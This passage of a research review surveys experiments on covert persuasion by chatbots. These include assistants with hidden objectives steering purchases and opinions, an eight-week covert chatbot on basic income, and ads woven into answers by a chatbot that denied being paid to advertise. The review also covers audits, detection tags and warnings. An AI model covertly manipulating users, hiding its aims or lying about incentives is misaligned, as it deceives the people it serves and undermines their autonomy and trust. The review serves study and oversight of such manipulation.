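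Measurement error may also hide a real connection. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. The researchers also counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge. In the other two subjects, instructions to manipulate did make a difference. In finance, 49% strengthened their view, compared with 42% when the model had only a covert goal. In health, 59% strengthened their view, compared with 50%, and 55% changed sides, compared with 41%. More frequent manipulation might have caused these differences, but the researchers would need counts from those conversations to tell.

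The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that propensity is an unreliable guide to efficacy. This is a problem for a school checking the study assistant, which resembles the model with only a covert goal. That model moved policy opinions about as far as the openly manipulative one, yet a school that counted guilt trips and false urgency in the assistant's answers would find few.

### Assistants that try to help as the baseline

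Sabour and colleagues compared their manipulative assistants with one instructed to help. Each participant worked through three imagined situations, either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine, a clothes shop) or personal troubles such as criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription, and the harmful ways of coping included blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten exchanges with an assistant built on GPT-4o.

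The neutral assistant moved people to the good option in 32% of purchases and 28% of personal troubles, compared with about 5% and 12% for the manipulative assistants. The gap in harmful choices between the groups therefore combines the harm the manipulative assistants did with the help they withheld. Separating the two would require another group that decided without an assistant. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since a shopper who asks for advice expects helpful advice. But it matters when comparing this study with Google's, because an effect looks larger against a helpful baseline and smaller against a slanted one.

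A manipulative assistant with a list of established psychological tactics did about as well as one without it. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even the assistant without the list had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses, and it received 100 points for steering the person to the target option and none for the good one. An operator who only wrote "recommend the subscription" might get a weaker result.

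The tactics may even have made participants more likely to notice the assistant's hidden aim. Nobody asked them whether they suspected anything, but in the purchase decisions, 29% of those who talked to the tactical assistant said it seemed to have a motive of its own, compared with 13% for the simpler assistant and none for the neutral one. In the decisions about personal troubles, 8% to 10% voiced suspicion of the manipulative assistants, not clearly more than the 2.5% who suspected the neutral one. Each group had only about 40 people, so these differences are imprecise. They suggest that an assistant can hide an aim more easily when advising on emotional matters, although the assistants also changed fewer choices there.

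### Real petitions and real money

All of those choices were hypothetical or involved small bonuses and invented organisations. The AI Security Institute has run dozens of experiments with over 80,000 participants, and in some of them it asked people for real commitments. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked to British adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A control group talked to a model about something unrelated, such as recycling.

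A conversation of about seven minutes with a model raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave £0.08 more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so this was not open persuasion.

The effect on signing is two or three times the one Google found, partly because the studies used different baselines. Google's baseline was the card group, which had just read six arguments for one side. The British control group had been discussing recycling, so that study's result includes the effect of hearing about the cause at all, and a plain leaflet might have gained some of the same signatures.

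The experiments also cast doubt on the usual practice of measuring attitudes and assuming that actions follow. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective for changing attitudes and the least effective for gaining signatures, though it still added 16 points. The most effective strategy for gaining signatures, which added 24 points, let the model mix all the techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8, so this result can't establish that the two effects are unrelated. A better indication that they can differ is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A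 system can change what people do by mobilising one side, without changing anyone's opinion. A tester who only asked the study assistant's users what they thought of rent control would miss an effect on who turned out to vote.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers. On political issues, the AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In a separate experiment, it was over three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Much of the advantage on political issues seems to come from how much the AI writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and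 speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

That contest varied who did the persuading but not whether the aim was hidden, so it is evidence about persuasion in general. The table shows how much evidence about concealment each experiment can provide.

| Experiment | Was the aim hidden? | Baseline | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | One-sided cards | Small bonuses, invented causes |
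| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | An assistant that tried to help | Nothing real |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Yes | A chat on an unrelated subject | Real signatures, small donations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert contest | Not what it tested | Human persuaders and an unrelated chat | Opinions, and real donations |
| Smith and colleagues | Yes for one group, disclosed to the other | The same chatbot without disclosure | Beliefs |

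Only the last of these experiments compared a hidden aim with a disclosed one. The first three measured total steering, some of which would presumably have remained if the model had disclosed its aim. They meet the first two conditions of the working definition but did not include the disclosure test. Adding a group that saw a notice would have been easy.

All the participants had agreed to take part in research, and most were paid for their time. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suspect that the hard part is getting people to talk to the model at all. This is fairly reassuring about open campaigning but less so about covert influence, because successful cases would leave little public evidence and students with homework to finish are already talking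 to the assistant.

### Steering what people learn

The first experiments on learning studied writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3, that the researchers had set to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, these participants' own answers leaned towards that side. Their posts did too, but that is little evidence that their views had changed, since the assistant had written some of the words.

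Later experiments by Naaman's team at Cornell extended this to subjects such as the death penalty. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted their views, which makes it less likely that participants were simply defending sentences they had accepted. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to change which arguments came to mind.

None of this directly measures what anyone learned. The history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested are closer to a lesson, but that study also measured opinion. A student could get full marks on a factual quiz about the Seattle strike after reading either version. The study assistant's sentences are all true, so the students who absorbed its slant most thoroughly would score highest on a quiz about the content of its answers.

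*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, part of an AI Security Institute project on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Talking to a chatbot about political issues made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about as much as searching the internet themselves. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots routinely misinform voters, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot could give people a lopsided picture by carefully selecting which true statements to make.

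Asking people how much they feel they have learned is a poor substitute for testing them. In the petition experiments, the versions of the model that left people feeling they had learned most also changed their attitudes most (a correlation of about 0.86 in both experiments). In each conversation, the model's arguments were all for one side. If students rate their assistants by how much they feel they have learned, they may well rate the most persuasive one highest.

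### Weakening the ability to learn

An assistant can also harm learning without favouring any conclusion, by doing work that students need to do themselves. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their books, but 17% worse in an exam without the AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

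The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so the harm was hidden from them. But it was not covert influence under the working definition, because it did not push them towards any particular choice or opinion. A school should care about this harm at least as much as about covert influence, but it needs a different test and a different remedy. Removing a hidden instruction would not help students who copy answers, and a tutor that makes students think hard could still give them only one side's evidence.

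An experiment with three groups could tell the two apart. One group of students would use the study assistant, another the same model without the company's instruction, and a third only books and websites. The researchers could then do the following:

1. Ask every student, without the assistant, for the best reasons for and against rent control, and count how many they give on each side.
2. Repeat this some weeks later, since an effect that fades before the vote matters less.
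3. Set an unfamiliar question, such as whether to charge drivers to enter the city centre, and have teachers who don't know the groups mark the answers.

If the first group gives fewer reasons in favour of rent control than the second but does as well on the unfamiliar question, the instruction has steered what they learned. If both groups with an AI do worse on the unfamiliar question than the students with books, the assistant itself, rather than the instruction, has weakened their ability to learn.

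No widely reported experiment seems to have measured how a covertly slanted tutor affects learning, let alone over a school year. The evidence that hidden slants affect learning comes mostly from single sessions in which adults read or wrote something short and then gave an opinion. This is enough evidence to take the risk seriously, but not enough to estimate its size.

### What researchers may do to people

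Researchers who study covert influence have to mislead their participants to some extent. If a consent form says that the assistant will try to steer people towards a subscription, they will be on their guard, and the experiment will no longer measure covert influence. Sabour and colleagues described their experiment as a study of personalised help with decisions. Akbulut and colleagues told people that they were testing a new investment or health platform, or that the study had local non-profit partners, which did not exist. Their participants could not leave the browser window to check.

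A common compromise is to give participants a general warning, for instance that some information in the study may be one-sided and that a full explanation will follow. Even a general warning probably lowers the measured effect by making people more careful than they are at home, while paying them to sit through the conversation raises it. Nobody knows whether these two influences cancel out. Researchers could learn more about the warning's influence by varying how specific it is.

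The main protection for participants is the debriefing, an explanation given afterwards. Google's participants saw a video, read a text and had to pass a quiz on it. A quiz shows that people understood what had happened to them, but researchers would have to ask for their views again to find out whether the effect had gone. Debriefing also makes it hard to study how long covert influence lasts. Researchers who want to measure views a month later must either leave people misled for a month or tell them at once and spoil the measurement.

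Debriefing participants does not undo every effect of an experiment. According to the petition experiments' own figures, about 2,400 people signed only because of the conversation, and their names went to real campaigns. They signed knowingly, could stop at any point and were debriefed, but every conversation pushed in the campaign's direction. Google, by contrast, randomly assigned people to hear the case for or against a policy. This roughly balances the effect on the public, and any experiment on a live political question should do the same.

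Low stakes also protect participants, but they limit what a study can show. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers must pick topics on which a shift in belief will do no lasting harm, and people may be most easily swayed on those topics. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with physical or mental health conditions. But the simulated therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues harmed a vulnerable 2% of users, and a study that screens out such people can't detect that kind of harm.

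Most of the study assistant's users are under 18, so an experiment on them would need their parents' permission as well as their own. It should use a subject the town is not about to vote on, slant the assistant toward each side for equal numbers of students, and end with a lesson that covers what each group missed. This would show whether the assistant can steer students, but not how many it has already steered on rent control.

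## Measuring effects on political opinion in ordinary use

Only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A student who asks the study assistant about rent control has brought up the subject herself, but a company that wants to steer users of a general chatbot has to wait for them to raise a political subject or have the chatbot raise it. Experiments that pay people to discuss a policy with a model leave out this difficulty.

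### What large surveys found about open persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, while tailoring its arguments to the person added less than half a point. About 19% of the models' factual claims were mostly inaccurate, and the most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims.

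404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a 2025 Nature study by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. When the chatbot argued for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of earlier video adverts. Scientific American reports that the results were even more striking in Canada and Poland.

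These results may not carry over to covert influence. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. In both studies, the researchers also made sure that a political conversation took place. A covert persuader has fewer chances to persuade and has to keep each remark short to avoid suspicion.

Other differences could make covert influence stronger. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased, so hiding the aim may make each argument more effective. Real users also know their chatbot well and may talk to it every day for months. The surveys can't show the net effect of these differences.

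### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. The service offered web search, file uploads and voice, and users could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5.

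After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view on universal basic income;
- 1,106 people got the same chatbot without the instruction;
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because many everyday conversations touch on jobs, money or automation. The hidden instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", told the model to add one or two sentences for or against the policy when such a topic gave it a natural opening, and otherwise not to mention the policy. A second model checked each mention, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. For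 eight weeks from 5 August 2026, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

By the end, the covert chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from just below zero to 0.069. The effect was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The shift of 1 percentage point in support for a $1,500 monthly payment could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys, which asked only one question about basic income, showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was growing.

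### How often the argument reached anyone

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. This raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or roughly two conversations per person in eight weeks.

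The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone who was assigned the covert chatbot, including people who never received its argument. To estimate the effect on those it reached, Velez and colleagues divided by the increase in the share of people who received the argument:

effect on those reached = effect on everyone assigned ÷ increase in the share reached

The instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey. This is lower than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD, or 0.068 SD with the researchers' unrounded figures. This calculation assumes that the instruction affected only people who received the argument, and that it didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard.

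The effect of the covert chatbot was a tenth that of the open conversation because its argument reached about half as many people and changed their opinions about a fifth as much.

Length probably explains some of the difference between the covert and open effects. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had received their last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers warn against treating this as causal, since people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this group.

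The open conversation's effect would also have faded, but the researchers cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured how fast. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

An earlier test on the same service measured the effect of a hidden instruction when people were already discussing the subject. Researchers asked users to talk to the chatbot about social media. They instructed the chatbot to argue to half of the users that social media is good for mental health and to hide this aim, and to give the other half a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the basic income instruction. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

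This is closer to the study assistant's situation, since students writing an essay on rent control will ask about it whatever the company does. The researchers hadn't registered the test in advance, and social media is a different kind of issue from a local vote. Still, 0.17 SD seems a better guess than 0.034 SD for a slanted tutor's effect.

### What users noticed

The covert chatbot was subtle, but its users gave different ratings from users of the unmodified one. On five-point scales, they agreed more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13) or keep using it (by 0.14). In standard deviations, each of these differences was more than three times as large as the shift in opinion on basic income.

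Ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade people rose by an average of 0.13 SD for the covert chatbot, compared with 1.55 SD for the open conversation. The smaller increase does not establish that users recognized the covert persuasion, since a few people could have become very suspicious or many slightly uneasy. Users trusted the covert chatbot about as much as the unmodified one and sent about as many messages. The consent form had also warned everyone that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

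### How many people a test needs

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error for the covert chatbot was 0.018 SD:

smallest effect reliably detected = 2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 SD

The measured effect of 0.034 SD is below that. If it is the true effect, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting it, even with the more lenient one-sided test. Any estimate below about 0.03 SD would not have been significant on that test, so a significant estimate from an experiment of this size is more likely to be too high than too low.

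A plain comparison of two equal groups needs far more people:

people needed in each group = 2 × 7.84 ÷ (effect in SDs)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared, the same number as in the formula for comparing two percentages. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires about 13,600 people in each group.

| Effect to detect | Example | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open conversation about basic income | 121 |
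| 0.17 SD | The slanted chatbot on social media | 543 |
| 0.12 SD | X's ranked feed | 1,089 |
| 0.034 SD | The covert chatbot on basic income | 13,564 |

Velez and colleagues got as precise an estimate as they did from 2,566 people because they had asked everyone about basic income several times before the experiment began. Most of the variation in people's opinions already existed by then, and adjusting for their earlier answers removed much of it, which cut the standard error by roughly half. With equally good earlier measurements, a study of about 5,600 people in total could reliably detect an effect of 0.034 SD, instead of the 27,000 needed without them.

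### What a regulator can do with such results

The study assistant's company could test its product on 1,000 students, giving half of them a version without the hidden instruction, and report "no significant effect on political views". A simple comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 SD or more, so the company could honestly report this result even if the assistant's effect were five times that of the covert chatbot.

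A regulator should therefore decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. The interval for the covert chatbot excludes an effect of 0.1 SD, but not one of 0.05 SD. If an interval is too wide to exclude an effect that size, the test is inconclusive, and the regulator shouldn't let the company present it as a pass.

Checking the chatbot's answers takes much less data. In the experiment, the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 11% of conversations that offered an opening. If the unmodified version would do so in 1% (an assumed figure), about 85 such conversations from each version would be enough to detect the difference. The auditor has to suspect the right subject, and the result wouldn't show whether anyone's opinion had changed. But an audit should normally come first, because it needs only 170 conversations rather than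 a survey of 27,000 people.

Badouard (2026) reports in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are already bringing in data specialists to develop audit methods for chatbots. The first round of France's presidential election is on 18 April 2027.

If an audit finds a slant, the company is best placed to measure its effect. With millions of users, it could remove the instruction behind the slant for a random sample and survey both groups, without exposing anyone to more steering than before. Under the EU ban, an authority that finds the instruction can prove an objective instead of an effect, so it wouldn't need to detect a shift of 0.034 SD.

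### Two readings of a small effect

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert influence through instructions alone is probably weak. To persuade more people, a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the influence easier to spot and might annoy customers. The researchers used the openly persuasive instruction to generate new replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations. A model that predicts user preferences scored these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert chatbot's. A company could instead have its chatbot lean slightly left or right on everything, but that would change answers on many subjects and give auditors more chances to notice.

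In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expects chatbots to have limited influence outside experiments, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

But the experiment was deliberately limited to one issue, with a sentence or two at a time and no training to make the model more persuasive. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A determined company could use this method or have its chatbot draw on slanted sources. Its users might also trust the chatbot more than participants trusted a research chatbot they had used for a month.

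The objection that the experiment was too short is weaker. Effects didn't grow from week to week, and users whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities for persuasion had over twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their opinions didn't shift any further. A longer campaign of the same kind might therefore have little more effect, though the data don't rule out a modest gain from repetition.

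Even a small effect could matter in a close vote, but the experiment can't confirm that a covert chatbot would switch as many as 1% of its users. It is also less directly comparable to a real vote because its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects would largely have cancelled out in a referendum. A company with a preferred result would push everyone the same way and waste part of its effort on people who already agreed.

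The reassuring conclusion applies much better to general chatbots, where politics seldom comes up, than to the study assistant. The experiment also provides little evidence about slants that come from training, which can affect every answer on a subject without the system having to bring the subject up.

### Feeds that steer without a conversation

A social media feed can show people political posts even if they never bring up politics. It determines which posts they see every time they open the app, and few users know what it has left out. In early field experiments, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Even so, none of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

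The later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests a reason. Switching the ranked feed on moved political views by 0.12 SD, but switching it off moved them by only 0.017 SD, which could easily be chance. About 3,760 people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 SD.

The ranked feed made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely, and cut posts from news organisations by 58%. Turning the ranking off leaves much of its influence in place, because people who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. A chronological feed would have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of people who had never switched.

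Another possible explanation is that the participants who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, only 24% of the total, had deliberately chosen it and may react differently from people who accept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

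Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Other researchers have changed it with new rankings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts down X's feed for ten days narrowed this gap by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

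Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They saw either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, without knowing which. One alternative promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, another replaced some political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties, and a third added news from reliable outlets.

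On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees. The gap in the US has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so this reduction equals two to three years of growth. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might have been larger if the platforms had changed their apps as well.

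| Experiment | What changed | How long | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | A hidden instruction to argue about basic income | 8 weeks | 0.034 SD against the user's earlier view |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD in a conservative direction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarisation |

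These effects are on different outcomes, and feelings about a party are probably harder to change than opinions on a policy few people have thought about, so the table can't show that feeds are more powerful than chatbots. But a feed can shift political views without making an argument of its own, as the table shows, so an audit has to compare what the feed includes with what it leaves out.

The X experiment also suggests that regulators should test feeds on new users. Long-standing users would still follow the accounts that a platform's ranking had led them to, so switching it off for them might not change their views even if the ranking had shaped those views. A better test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed before they have followed anyone, and survey both groups some months later.

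## Finding out whether users notice

Measuring a chatbot's effect on opinion can take thousands of people and several months. Asking users whether they noticed anything takes far less work, and their answers help show whether an influence was covert under the working definition. Users' complaints can also reveal an influence that nobody was looking for, as happened with Grok in May 2025.

These two uses conflict, because a school that has had no complaints about the study assistant can't tell whether the assistant is honest or its slant is well hidden.

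### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024; a later version appeared in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back*, 2025). A language model inferred each user's age, interests and personality from what they typed, and the software picked a product related to the topic. The researchers instructed the chatbot to mention the product "subtly and smoothly" and in a positive light.

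The researchers told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for three set tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, and then for whatever they liked. The chatbot gave some participants no adverts, some unlabelled adverts, and others adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people.

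In the four groups with adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant believed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn "simply because they are popular and trustable sources", and others mistook the advertisers' links for references. A survey that asked only whether participants noticed brands would have made the adverts seem much more open than they were. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link overlooked it, and at most four clicked on it.

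Participants who used GPT-4o rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none. The adverts are unlikely to have made the answers better, because an automated judge gave a smaller model lower scores when it had to insert adverts. Labelling the adverts lowered participants' ratings. The groups were small, so the estimates of these differences in ratings are imprecise.

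After learning about the adverts, some participants said they felt angry or tricked. Across all six groups, 26 people named manipulation as a drawback of advertising through chatbots. One complained that the chatbot had said no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise. About 18 participants had asked the chatbot about adverts during the conversation. An investigator with access to a product's logs could search for such questions, but finding none would prove little.

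### Why a direct question misleads

Tang and colleagues had participants rate the chatbot before any question mentioned advertising. Most began to describe the adverts negatively only when later questions asked about products and adverts. Some may have disliked the adverts all along, while others may have got the idea from the questions. Asking students "Did you feel that the assistant was trying to manipulate you?" has the same drawback, because it suggests there was something to notice.

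People also misjudge what has influenced them. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants in the Cornell team's experiments with slanted writing suggestions did not realise what was happening. Users may also see bias where there is none. For example, a student who strongly supports rent control may mistake a balanced answer for a hostile one.

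### Comparing suspicion between groups

A tester can allow for both mistakes by putting the same questions to people who met no deliberate influence. For the study assistant, the procedure could be:

1. **Assign students at random** to the study assistant or to the same model without the company's instruction.
2. **Ask for their views on rent control** before asking about the assistant, because questions about manipulation might change those views.
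3. **Ask an open question,** such as "What do you think the assistant was trying to achieve?" Smith and colleagues asked this in their experiment before revealing the chatbot's hidden aim.
4. **Ask whether the assistant favoured any view,** and if so, which one.
5. **Name specific slants,** including some that nobody planted. If as many students report a slant towards longer school days as one against rent control, they are probably guessing.
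6. **Prevent students from changing earlier answers,** since each question gives away more than the one before.
7. **Compare the groups** on every question, with scorers who don't know which assistant a student used.

Suppose 200 students use each version and give these answers:

| What students report | Study assistant | Same model without the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was pushing some view | 30 (15%) | 24 (12%) | 3 points |
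| It was pushing the case against rent control | 18 (9%) | 6 (3%) | 6 points |

Although 15% of the students suspected the assistant, 12% were just as suspicious of a model without the instruction, so the 15% can't be read as the share who caught the assistant. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 10 points.

The second row is better evidence, despite including fewer students, because those who noticed the slant will tend to name the same aim, while those who are merely suspicious will guess different ones. The interval for the difference in that row runs from about 1 to 11 points. A tester would need about 2,030 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size seen for general suspicion, and about 240 per group for the specific slant. The result also supports calling the slant hidden, because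 91% of the students who used the slanted assistant did not identify it.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found a similar pattern in a real experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to push these books and hide that it was doing so, 14.6% of shoppers reported bias. When it only listed them first, with neutral descriptions, the published scores imply that about 10% did. Reports of bias differed by less than 5 points, although the hidden push raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book from 27% to 41%.

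Here too, the books shoppers named were more informative than their suspicion of bias. Among shoppers who reported bias, an average of 68% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored, compared with 38% when the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first. That chatbot was an imperfect control, because listing the sponsored books first also favours them.

### Tags that point out manipulation

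Smith and colleagues designed their interface to make users notice manipulation during a conversation. The chatbot in their experiment might, for example, nudge someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used an emotional, cognitive or social tactic. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the phrase and showed the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

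Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, on a 100-point scale. The interface also lowered trust in this chatbot. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5, and intention to act on its advice fell from 4.2 to 3.2.

Even when they could see the tags, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and in about 40% they continued without any resistance. An investigator searching ordinary logs for accusations of manipulation would presumably find even fewer.

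The experiment provides no false alarm rate. The manipulative model had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the software took the tags from that plan. A commercial product would have to infer the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies and agreed only moderately about which tactics were present, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance.

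False alarms would add up over a conversation. The informed GPT-4.1 judge in the hidden-intentions test wrongly tagged an average of 10% of honest replies. If a detector had that error rate and its errors were independent, it would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of making at least one false tag in a conversation with seven honest replies.

### A one-paragraph lesson

Warning users about AI persuasion in general does not require a tool that detects it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

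The two experiments had 3,208 American participants, who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The chatbot argued against each participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle. Warnings reduced the shift in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling one group which side the chatbot would argue for, in addition to the warning, did not detectably reduce the shift further.

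The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics and persuasion strategies. In points, the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 on a 100-point scale, while the average shift without a warning was 8.4. That suggests a reduction of only about a quarter, although the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings almost certainly helped, but the 48% is less certain than its narrow interval implies.

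*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a longer lesson that also worked, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. It lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI and raised their self-reported AI literacy, but the rise in literacy did not explain why they were harder to persuade. Schools therefore shouldn't assume that the students who claim to understand AI best are the hardest to persuade.

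### Whether disclosure ends the influence

Disclosure had much less effect in other experiments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, and neither explanation reduced the shift in their views. In the bookshop experiment, the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61% to 55% when a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added. That difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1.

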